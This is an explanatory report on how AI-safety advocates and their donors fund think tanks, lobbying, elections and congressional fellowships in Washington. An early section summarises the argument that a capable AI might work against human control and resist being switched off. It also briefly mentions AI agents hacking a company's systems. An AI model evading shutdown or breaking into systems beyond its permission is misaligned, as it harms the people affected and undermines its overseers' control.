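# Existential-risk advocates in Washington: how they arrived and what funding does to their policy positions

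## The advocates, their funders and the legal forms their money takes

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for policy mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In Washington they write reports at think tanks, advise members of Congress and lobby, and since 2025 they have also spent money on elections. A few very rich donors, most of whom made their fortunes in technology, pay for much of this work. These donors give through several legal forms, which differ in what the money may be used for and how much the public learns about where it came from.

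In policy usage, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass-casualty or society-wide harm, such as a pandemic started with an engineered pathogen. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. The distinction matters in Washington because many of the early donors cared most about extinction, while bills on the subject mostly address the broader category.

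### From online forums to philanthropy

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Engineers train such systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and advocates argue that nobody can yet reliably check what aims a system has picked up in training. In their view, almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system with slightly wrong aims could end up working against human control. They also worry about misuse, such as someone using a system to make a bioweapon.

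Sceptics dispute most of these steps. Some doubt that training produces stable aims, others doubt that companies would keep running a system they could not control, and many researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions the incident, which was a real failure of control but fell far short of threatening human survival.

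Philosophers and programmers developed the argument well before any company was close to building such a system. Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher, published an influential definition of existential risk in 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded a small institute on the subject in 2000 and in 2009 started LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who became one of the small group's main donors, recalls that almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety then lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people at an Oxford institute. He gives this as the reason his collaborators are where they are (Tallinn (2025), *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*).

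Large-scale money came mostly through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* also describes EA as a social and ideological movement that values empiricism, impartiality and sometimes technocracy. Transformer is a news outlet that discloses Coefficient Giving as its main funder. EA donors typically compare causes before they compare charities. They ask how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. Extinction scores very high on the first question, especially for someone who also counts future generations, and in the early 2010s AI risk had almost no funders. The third question has always been the hardest to answer, especially for policy work, where a donor can rarely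 tell whether a grant changed a vote.

Not every AI safety advocate is an effective altruist. Some who were close to the movement now keep their distance, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried badly damaged the movement's reputation. He was a cryptocurrency billionaire who promoted effective altruism, invested early in Anthropic and went to prison for fraud.

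### Who pays

No funder described here publishes a clear annual total for AI policy, so most available figures cover AI safety as a whole, which includes much laboratory research. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an unofficial digest on an EA forum, collects best guesses for about a dozen funders. By its estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied around 70% of the money in 2025 and will supply a bit over half in 2026, as other donors give more. The bulletin's table counts some money twice, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that one funder is dominant.

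**Coefficient Giving** was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The organization began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

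Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The largest AI safety grant it has ever approved, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new research organisation, and not to anyone in Washington. The bulletin's guess for 2025 is $400 million, which counts public grants from two whole Coefficient funds. Part of the $49 million gap may therefore be policy money, but the guess is too rough to show how much.

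The best indication of Coefficient Giving's policy budget is its 2026 job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. It describes a new US AI policy team whose grantmakers will allocate "tens of millions of dollars per year—and sometimes substantially more". It is unclear whether that sum is for each grantmaker or for the whole team. The team works under Caleb Watney, whose appointment Coefficient announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney also runs Coefficient's government relations, and came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Coefficient had supported early on.

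**The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)** organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, who made his first fortune as a co-founder of the video-calling company Skype. He gives partly in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2020) reported gifts of Ether and Bitcoin to a London AI company, worth about $750,000 when he made them. He also tied a five-year pledge to the price of Ether. For 2024 the pledge was 20,000 times Ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million, and his donations funded $51 million in grants across all causes.

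In SFF's 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn then decided how far to defer to each evaluator, software combined the estimates, and he could adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the total at $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had forecast. It gives no subtotal for policy, but seven of the listed recipients do substantial work on US AI policy: the AI Policy Institute, the RAND Corporation's technology and security centre, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Their recommendations add up to about $5.7 million, a sixth of the round, though some of that depends on matching gifts from other donors, and another reader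 might count different groups as policy organisations. Tallinn also has firmer policy views than most donors. The announcement lists among his priorities speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres, and off-switches.

**The Future of Life Institute (FLI)** is a charity that makes grants and runs its own campaigns. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes policy work in the European Union and the United States. FLI started in 2014, and Elon Musk soon paid for its first programme of academic grants in AI safety. Since 2021, most of its funding has come from one gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI doesn't state the amount on its finances page. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts it at $665.8 million, while Ömer Ergin, of the cryptocurrency news site COINTURK, puts it at $500 million. Both are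 weak sources, and the gap may just be the difference between the tokens' value on the day of the gift and the amount FLI received for them.

FLI spent about $17 million in 2024, according to unaudited figures, with 49% going to grants to other organisations and 11% to media and outreach. It received $85,000 from individual and new donors that year, and FLI's *Finances* attributes the rest of its income to its endowment. Most of that endowment seems to be held outside FLI's own accounts, since its *2023 financial statement* shows $372.7 million in grants to charities in 2022 and only $1.2 million in net assets at the end of 2023. FLI therefore has little need to please new donors. It says that donors do not influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who sits on its board, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. That fits with Ergin's report that Buterin disagrees with FLI's turn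 towards political action, which has gone ahead anyway.

**Staff of AI companies** are the newest source and potentially the largest. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that other employees have committed shares that the company says it will match. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the founders' pledges at $112 billion at that price. Within days the company's value fell to just over $1 trillion, which would cut that figure by about a third. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

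Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI policy. Global health and animal welfare groups are courting the same donors. For now the documented gifts are small and personal. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025), for example, lists about $360,000 that one donor gave after selling some OpenAI shares, more than ten times what they had given in any earlier year.

### One million dollars, four ways

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has $1 million to give and wants Congress to regulate advanced AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sets the rules for nonprofits, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) sets the rules for federal elections. As the money moves closer to a candidate, the engineer first loses the tax deduction, then anonymity, and finally the right to give any one recipient more than a few thousand dollars. The amounts below are for 2026.

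**A 501(c)(3) charity.** Think tanks, universities and FLI itself take this form, which gets its name from a section of the tax code. The gift is tax-deductible, and for someone in the top bracket the deduction is worth at most about $350,000. The charity may spend the whole million on research, briefings and public education, but only part of it on lobbying, which here means urging legislators or the public to support or oppose specific legislation. Charities that lobby regularly tend to choose a formula that the IRS offers. It allows 20% of the first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million a year. If the engineer's gift were the charity's whole budget, it could spend

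$$0.20 \times \$500{,}000 + 0.15 \times \$500{,}000 = \$175{,}000$$

on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that ($43,750) on asking the public to contact their representatives. A charity needs a budget of $17 million to reach the ceiling.

These limits on lobbying generally don't cover advice that a committee requests in writing, or a study that sets out the evidence fairly and then concludes in favour of a bill, provided that the study doesn't urge readers to contact Congress. A think tank can therefore do a lot to shape legislation without using up its lobbying allowance. A charity may never campaign for or against a candidate, however.

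The charity must publish an annual return showing its finances and the grants it makes. It reports large donors to the IRS but may remove their names from the public copy. If the engineer first put the money into a private foundation, the foundation would have to publish its grants, and it could not earmark any of them for lobbying.

If the engineer gives to a **501(c)(4) social-welfare nonprofit**, the gift is not deductible, but the group may spend the entire million on lobbying. It may also do election work as long as that is not its primary activity. The IRS has never set a percentage, but lawyers commonly advise staying below half, which in this example means somewhat under $500,000. The group does not have to name the engineer publicly or, since 2020, to the IRS. If it employs lobbyists, it must report to Congress every quarter how much it spent on lobbying and on which issues, but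 generally not who provided the money. If it buys election advertisements, FEC rules require it to name people who gave for that purpose, though those who gave for general support can usually stay anonymous.

A donor can also use an ordinary company, which has no tax exemption to lose and so is not bound by the limits on charities. Coefficient's US staff, for instance, typically work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a limited liability company rather than a 501(c)(3).

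**A super PAC** is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can spend all of the million on advertisements that tell voters whom to support. It must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year, and the FEC publishes the list.

That disclosure has two gaps. First, if the engineer gives to a 501(c)(4) and the 501(c)(4) gives to the super PAC, the list will normally show only the nonprofit's name. People call election spending "dark money" when the public cannot see its original donors. Second, if a donor gives in the last three weeks or so before a general election, the super PAC normally reports the gift about a month after the vote.

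**Direct gifts to candidates.** For the 2025–2026 elections, an individual may give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, or usually $7,000 across the primary and general elections. The Supreme Court struck down the overall cap in 2014, but the engineer would still have to give to 143 candidates to use up the million. Campaigns also report the names and employers of donors who give more than $200. The limit applies to each person, so a hundred colleagues could lawfully give one candidate a total of $700,000, provided they use their own money and the company does not reimburse them.

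### The order in which the channels opened

AI safety donors started with research and reached elections about ten years later. They kept the older channels going as they added new ones.

- **2015, research grants.** Coefficient Giving dates its first AI safety funding to this year. Policy research in Washington got its first very large grant in 2019, when Open Philanthropy paid for a new centre at Georgetown University.
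- **2022, paid fellows.** The Horizon fellowship began recruiting people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices and federal agencies.
- **2023, lobbying.** The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made AI a live subject in Congress, and advocates set up groups that could lobby openly on it.
- **2025, elections.** Advocates launched Public First, a network that raises money for super PACs. Bankman-Fried had put millions into the 2022 congressional primaries, but his stated cause was pandemic prevention.

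## Grants to think tanks and university centres

Few congressional aides have a technical background, so members of Congress rely on outside experts, many of them at think tanks, when writing rules for AI. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Its AI grants to one centre at Georgetown University come to about $102 million, a little under a third of that.

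### From a grant to a briefing

Research grants influence policy slowly, mostly through the people they fund. The funder picks a topic, and a centre hires staff to work on it. The staff publish reports, brief officials and testify to Congress, and some of them later take government jobs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has gone through all of these steps.

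In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies how AI and other new technologies affect national and international security. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to intervene in AI more often as the technology improved, and it wanted officials to have good advice by then. It also thought that people in national security cared too much about staying technologically ahead of other countries, since a lead doesn't prevent accidents and a race for it could make them more likely. For this argument it cited *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig for another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Open Philanthropy had also paid for outreach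 about that report.

CSET then hired people whom officials would take seriously. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy in effect took references on him from defence and intelligence leaders. The founding team included a former senior China analyst at the CIA, a former chief judge of the military's highest court and Helen Toner, who had advised policymakers on AI while working at Open Philanthropy. By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

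Those reports gave CSET's staff a way into official discussions. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a national commission on AI, on which Matheny sat, all cited CSET's research in their reports. In 2025 Toner testified to a House subcommittee about trade secrets in AI, and her colleague William Hannas testified to a Senate committee about Chinese technology transfer. Citations and hearings are evidence of access, but they don't show that anyone changed a vote. CSET (2026) makes a stronger claim, that its study of nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China. That may well be right, but think tanks have a strong incentive to overstate their influence.

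Preparing people for policy jobs was one of CSET's goals from the start. By 2021 former staff worked at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Their move into government may be the grant's most lasting effect, since a former analyst there can help write a policy and already knows whom to ask for advice. It is also the hardest to measure, because many of them would probably have gone into government anyway.

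### What CSET has received

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $105.25 million in four grants. The first was $55 million. Good Ventures also lists $8 million in general support, which it dates to January 2021. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million, and a separate grant provided $3.33 million for research on biology that could be misused. Press reports usually give the funding as $55 million followed by $42 million. The second figure is almost certainly the last two grants combined, which come to $42.25 million, so these reports leave out the $8 million.

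Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, still appears to be CSET's largest donor by a long way. CSET's *Funding Policy* sorts donors into bands by size, and Open Philanthropy is alone in the band for $10 million or more. Six donors are in the next band, which starts at $1 million, including the Musk Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Google's charitable arm. Suppose that the list covers every gift since 2019 and that every other donor gave the most its band allows. The others would then have given about $66 million between them, and Open Philanthropy's share would be

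$$\frac{105}{105 + 66} \approx 61\%.$$

The true share is probably well above that. For instance, Hewlett's band goes up to just under $10 million, while two of its grants to CSET were for $3 million in 2022 (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*) and $275,000 in 2024. But the list gives no annual amounts and still uses Coefficient's old name, so it is a poor guide to how much of CSET's 2026 budget comes from Coefficient.

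### Jason Matheny and the gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy listed Matheny's possible departure among the risks of its 2019 grant to CSET, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left in 2021 to oversee policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy still increased CSET's funding that August. In 2022 Matheny became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a much larger think tank that does most of its work for federal agencies, and within a year Open Philanthropy was giving RAND money to spend at his discretion.

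His background helps explain the trust. Before his intelligence career, he worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research into growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that he was unusually attentive to risks from new technologies and broadly shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively. When it first gave money to RAND, it cited his record in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House.

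Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) brought these gifts to wide attention. It described $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on "potential risks from advanced AI" and $10 million in May for biosecurity. The quoted phrase is the name of Open Philanthropy's grant programme, but Matheny assigned the money to a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy's own record shows $14 million for biosecurity. The difference may be due to a later top-up, but this is a guess.

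Open Philanthropy kept making grants after the controversy. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a third-party copy of the funder's records, lists the most recent large one.

| Date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| Spring 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
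| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| Undated | $5 million | Several programmes | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, China studies and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems | Longterm Wiki |

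These gifts total $56 million, and Matheny had discretion over all of them except possibly the last. That is a lot for AI policy research but not for RAND as a whole, which takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government. Coefficient is therefore very unlikely to be RAND's largest funder, though it may well be the largest funder of RAND's work on advanced AI. The centre that does much of this work is now called the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation AI Policy Research*. Longterm Wiki puts the centre's grant from Jaan Tallinn's 2025 round at about $1 million.

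The 2025 gift for testing pays for Canary, a project that RAND runs with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Canary's staff develop tests for dangerous capabilities and share the results with policymakers. The Audacious Project, a group of donors who fund large projects together, had already helped raise about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

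Jeff Alstott, an information scientist, worked with Matheny in the White House and then at RAND. RAND played a crucial role in drafting the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to a later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. So people who had recently worked on technology policy in the Biden White House were now at an outside organisation that was helping to write it.

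Such moves are common in Washington. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, intending to criticize both. It is less common that a single donor was the main funder of one of Matheny's employers and then a large funder of AI work at the next.

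### Smaller grants elsewhere

Open Philanthropy's support for CNAS began on a much smaller scale. One grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, provided $101,187 for a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways of preventing military AI from causing a war by miscalculation. Another provided $116,744 for work on AI and security by Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher who later argued for licensing advanced AI. CNAS has also received other Open Philanthropy grants, and it is unclear what share of its 2026 budget comes from Coefficient.

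Matsakis reported, citing one unnamed person, that CNAS was coordinating with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a newer group with money from the same funder. Neither organisation answered her questions. Two groups that share a funder and a subject would have good reasons to coordinate, but lawmakers who hear similar advice from both may not realise how closely they are connected.

Coefficient has since funded more of Washington's established institutions. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Coefficient in its top band, $1 million or more, alongside the US Defense Department and the embassy of the United Arab Emirates. The list doesn't give the purpose of the money, which may not have been for AI.

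### The licensing proposal of April 2023

In the month RAND received its first gift from Open Philanthropy, Alstott was trying to persuade Congress to make companies get a government licence before developing or releasing certain advanced AI models. On 19 April he emailed a detailed proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that the plan would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

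Politico published the story that October. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final. Hiday also said Open Philanthropy's money had not affected RAND's recommendations, and that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes."

By then licensing was a well-established idea in Congress. Matheny had recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included it in a legislative framework. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI, particularly biological ones. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor at CSET, testified beside him. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists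 in my soul." His remark is good evidence that the message reached him, though he had evidently been worried before he heard it.

The timing of the gift is weak evidence that it led to the proposal. By 19 April Alstott had a detailed draft and, by his own count, a large audience for it. He had probably begun before RAND could have spent much of a gift made that month. He was also a well-known effective altruist whose concerns about AI didn't depend on this grant.

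The secrecy is harder to defend, although drafts often circulate privately in Washington and Hiday's explanation is plausible. Forty congressional staff is a large readership for a document the public was not supposed to see. RAND's published reports go through review and name their funders, so outsiders can judge the argument and the interests behind it. Outsiders could not do that with this draft, even though RAND's name presumably helped Alstott get a hearing.

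### Whether the centres are independent

Tessa Baker of CSET acknowledged to Politico that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations. Alexa Whaley of CNAS told Politico that CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fit its mission.

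Of the three, CSET describes the most detailed written rules. Its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and from its own staff. Employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET records these in an internal register. An analyst with a conflict may have to leave a project. CSET also says it doesn't advocate for policies, although its reports may assess which actions would improve security. Its staff do sometimes argue for particular policies. In 2025 three of its analysts wrote in The Hill that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" if it stopped states from regulating AI.

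Such rules can stop a donor from rewriting a report, but they do much less to limit the donor's choice of whom to fund, which is probably how Open Philanthropy had most of its influence. It did not need to tell Matheny what to conclude, because it had backed him for his judgement and his concern about technological risk. Its gift to RAND came without instructions, and he could spend it as he chose, but it still made work on those risks more likely.

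CSET's funding was similar. Murdick has said it let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Baker said Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to work towards the mission stated in the grant agreement. Both accounts can be true, since a centre can have wide freedom within a mission it has agreed with its funder.

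CSET has done plenty of work that departs from its funder's priorities, which is some evidence for the claim of independence. Open Philanthropy helped found it partly out of worry about the pursuit of technological superiority, yet CSET called its 2025 spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Its staff also wrote about training for cybersecurity jobs and about how open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can help research. Many AI safety advocates had wanted to restrict such models.

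Other recent work is much closer to the original concern. CSET held a workshop in 2025 on AI systems that automate AI research, and Toner, its interim director since September 2025, plans to do more on the most advanced models. This mix of topics makes it hard to believe that Coefficient dictates the agenda. Coefficient could still have a subtler influence, because CSET's reputation for solid work on China also makes people more likely to listen when it writes about AI accidents. A report arguing that catastrophic AI risk is too speculative to justify new rules would be a stronger sign of independence. CSET's 2025 annual report doesn't mention one, though it doesn't mention a call for licensing either.

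In January 2024, RAND researchers reported an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The experiment was small and used models from 2023, so its result can't be applied to current ones. But it shows that RAND would publish a finding inconvenient for people worried about AI and bioweapons, even though Open Philanthropy had just given it millions of dollars for work on that subject.

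Both sides are more confident about donors' influence than the research justifies. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* lists the donors of 50 leading US think tanks, based on the think tanks' own disclosures. Quincy's researchers say that listing a donor doesn't impugn a think tank's independence, and a list alone can't show whether a gift changed a conclusion. *Hall of Mirrors*, a 2021 study by the economist Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues, offers stronger evidence, drawn from US companies and the nonprofits they support. After a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' did. Donors can evidently matter, but a company fighting a regulation is a different kind of donor from Open Philanthropy, so the result can't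 be assumed to apply to CSET or RAND.

The most direct allegation against Open Philanthropy's grants comes from outside these three centres. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher formerly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Politico that her superiors there had pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. A spokesperson replied that the centre had worked on large-scale biological threats long before its first such grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. The first point is a fair answer, but the second does not address Connell's complaint, which was about catastrophic risks, not existential ones. Her claim remains one person's disputed account. Other researchers would criticise the funder only anonymously because they feared losing grants, a fear that would discourage open disagreement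 even if it was unfounded.

Critics and defenders also disagree about whether more work on catastrophic risk crowds out other subjects. Hiday argued that analysts can study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time, which is clearly true, since a grant for one topic needn't take money from another. But Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which he thought would give AI rules only one burst of attention before moving on. If he was right, it matters a great deal which experts are available during that burst. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many people in technology disagreed with the movement about AI but had no funding or organisations to argue back with. That was somewhat exaggerated for think tanks in 2023, given how much technology companies already gave them, but he was probably right about existential risk in particular.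 A centre can add to that imbalance even if it follows all its independence rules.

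## Paying for staff in Congress and federal agencies

Fellows work full time for a member of Congress, a committee or a federal agency while an outside organisation pays their salary. A fellow in a senator's office is often present when staff decide what goes into a bill, whereas a think tank analyst can brief the staff but is rarely there for that decision. AI safety donors mainly support fellowships through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of a trial Open Philanthropy paid for in 2022.

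### Why Congress accepts free staff

In 1972 Congress created its own technical advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports for committees over 23 years. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw it. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich closed the office in the 1990s to make government smaller. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls that team "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, but he doesn't think it replaces the old office.

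According to Kosar, few politicians want to argue for more congressional staff because voters already believe Congress has too many. Money is a lesser obstacle. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, still a tiny share of the federal budget.

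Samuel Hammond, Graves's colleague, told Transformer that congressional aides keep telling him their bosses want to do something on AI but have given them no other direction. An aide in that position will usually welcome a colleague who understands the subject and costs the office nothing.

Kosar broadly approves of privately paid fellowships, but he asks why Congress borrows people it could hire. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, largely agrees. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that government needs permanent, in-house expertise and that fellowships are too small to provide it.

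### How a Horizon fellowship works

Zwetsloot is a political scientist who worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then helped launch CSET, the Georgetown centre. While hiring there in 2019, he kept meeting applicants who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and he had few training programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, already knew him. It agreed to incubate a fellowship because he had no charity of his own, and it provided almost $3 million for the first class. Horizon became a separate organisation after that trial.

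Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) gives its students the programme's current terms, which apply to the 2027 class.

Fellowship applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology such as AI or biotechnology well, but they don't need policy experience or a technical degree. Past fellows include historians and lawyers as well as engineers. Applicants apply to work in Congress, in the executive branch or at a think tank.

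From January to March, fellows take a part-time online course that they can fit around a job. It covers how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and ends with a weekend in Washington where they meet people who work on technology policy.

In April and May, Horizon fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Each office then decides whether to take the fellow. Horizon reports that most fellows get several offers and nearly all find a place.

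Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host office supervises and directs all their work. A standard placement lasts a year and may be renewed for another.

Horizon's standard fellows receive $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Junior fellows receive $78,000 a year for six-month placements and can work only at think tanks. For 2027, Horizon has added senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience and earn $190,000 or more. Horizon expects to place them where they can lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

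In 2023 the standard salary was $105,000, and Zwetsloot said Horizon shouldn't pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The new rate is still far below what an AI company would offer, but probably more than many permanent congressional aides in the same office earn.

Fellows can also move between hosts. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a graduate in biological threats who was due to start at a small security think tank and then move to the executive branch. Others go straight to Congress. In Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*, a 2025 economics graduate describes becoming an AI policy fellow at the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the first person to receive Horizon's congressional fellowship directly after an undergraduate degree. He had worked on Capitol Hill before,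 but his case does not fit well with the argument that Congress needs fellows because it lacks people with deep technical knowledge.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements by the time it began training its 2026 class of 35, the largest so far. More than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and the Pentagon, but that figure doesn't show how many Horizon diverted from other careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, says it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The programme had placed just over 50 people at the time, and the evidence was mostly interviews, including with fellows, who had reason to favour the programme.

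### What the rules allow

Politico's 2023 article on Open Philanthropy's network traced the legal basis for these placements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Washington Examiner later also claimed that the Act lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress as well as in the administration. This seems to be right for federal agencies but wrong for most of Congress.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow staff from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits, normally for up to two years, and the lending organisation can keep paying them. Borrowed staff are subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws, including a criminal ban on working on matters that affect their own or their employer's finances. The Act's definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch and some bodies that support Congress, such as the Library of Congress,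 but doesn't name the offices of senators and representatives, or their committees.

Each chamber sets its own rules for fellows in those offices. In the Senate, anyone paid by an outside source who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the code of conduct for Senate employees. Their supervisor must also report who pays them and how much. The House allows outside sponsors to pay fellows on the basis that the programme mainly educates the fellow. Under its ethics guidance, an office shouldn't give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge.

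These rules mostly target financial interests. They would apply to a chip company that paid an aide to write chip subsidies, but they are poorly suited to a philanthropist who wants AI regulated because he fears a catastrophe, since he may gain no money from the result. The formal sponsor is also Horizon, which takes no policy positions, and donors fund the fellows only through it. A Horizon fellow can therefore follow every rule while working on the subject the donor cares about.

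### The 2023 investigation

Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It drew on interviews, grant records and the biographies of fellows on Horizon's website. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer plan AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, co-author of the licensing framework. Other fellows had worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

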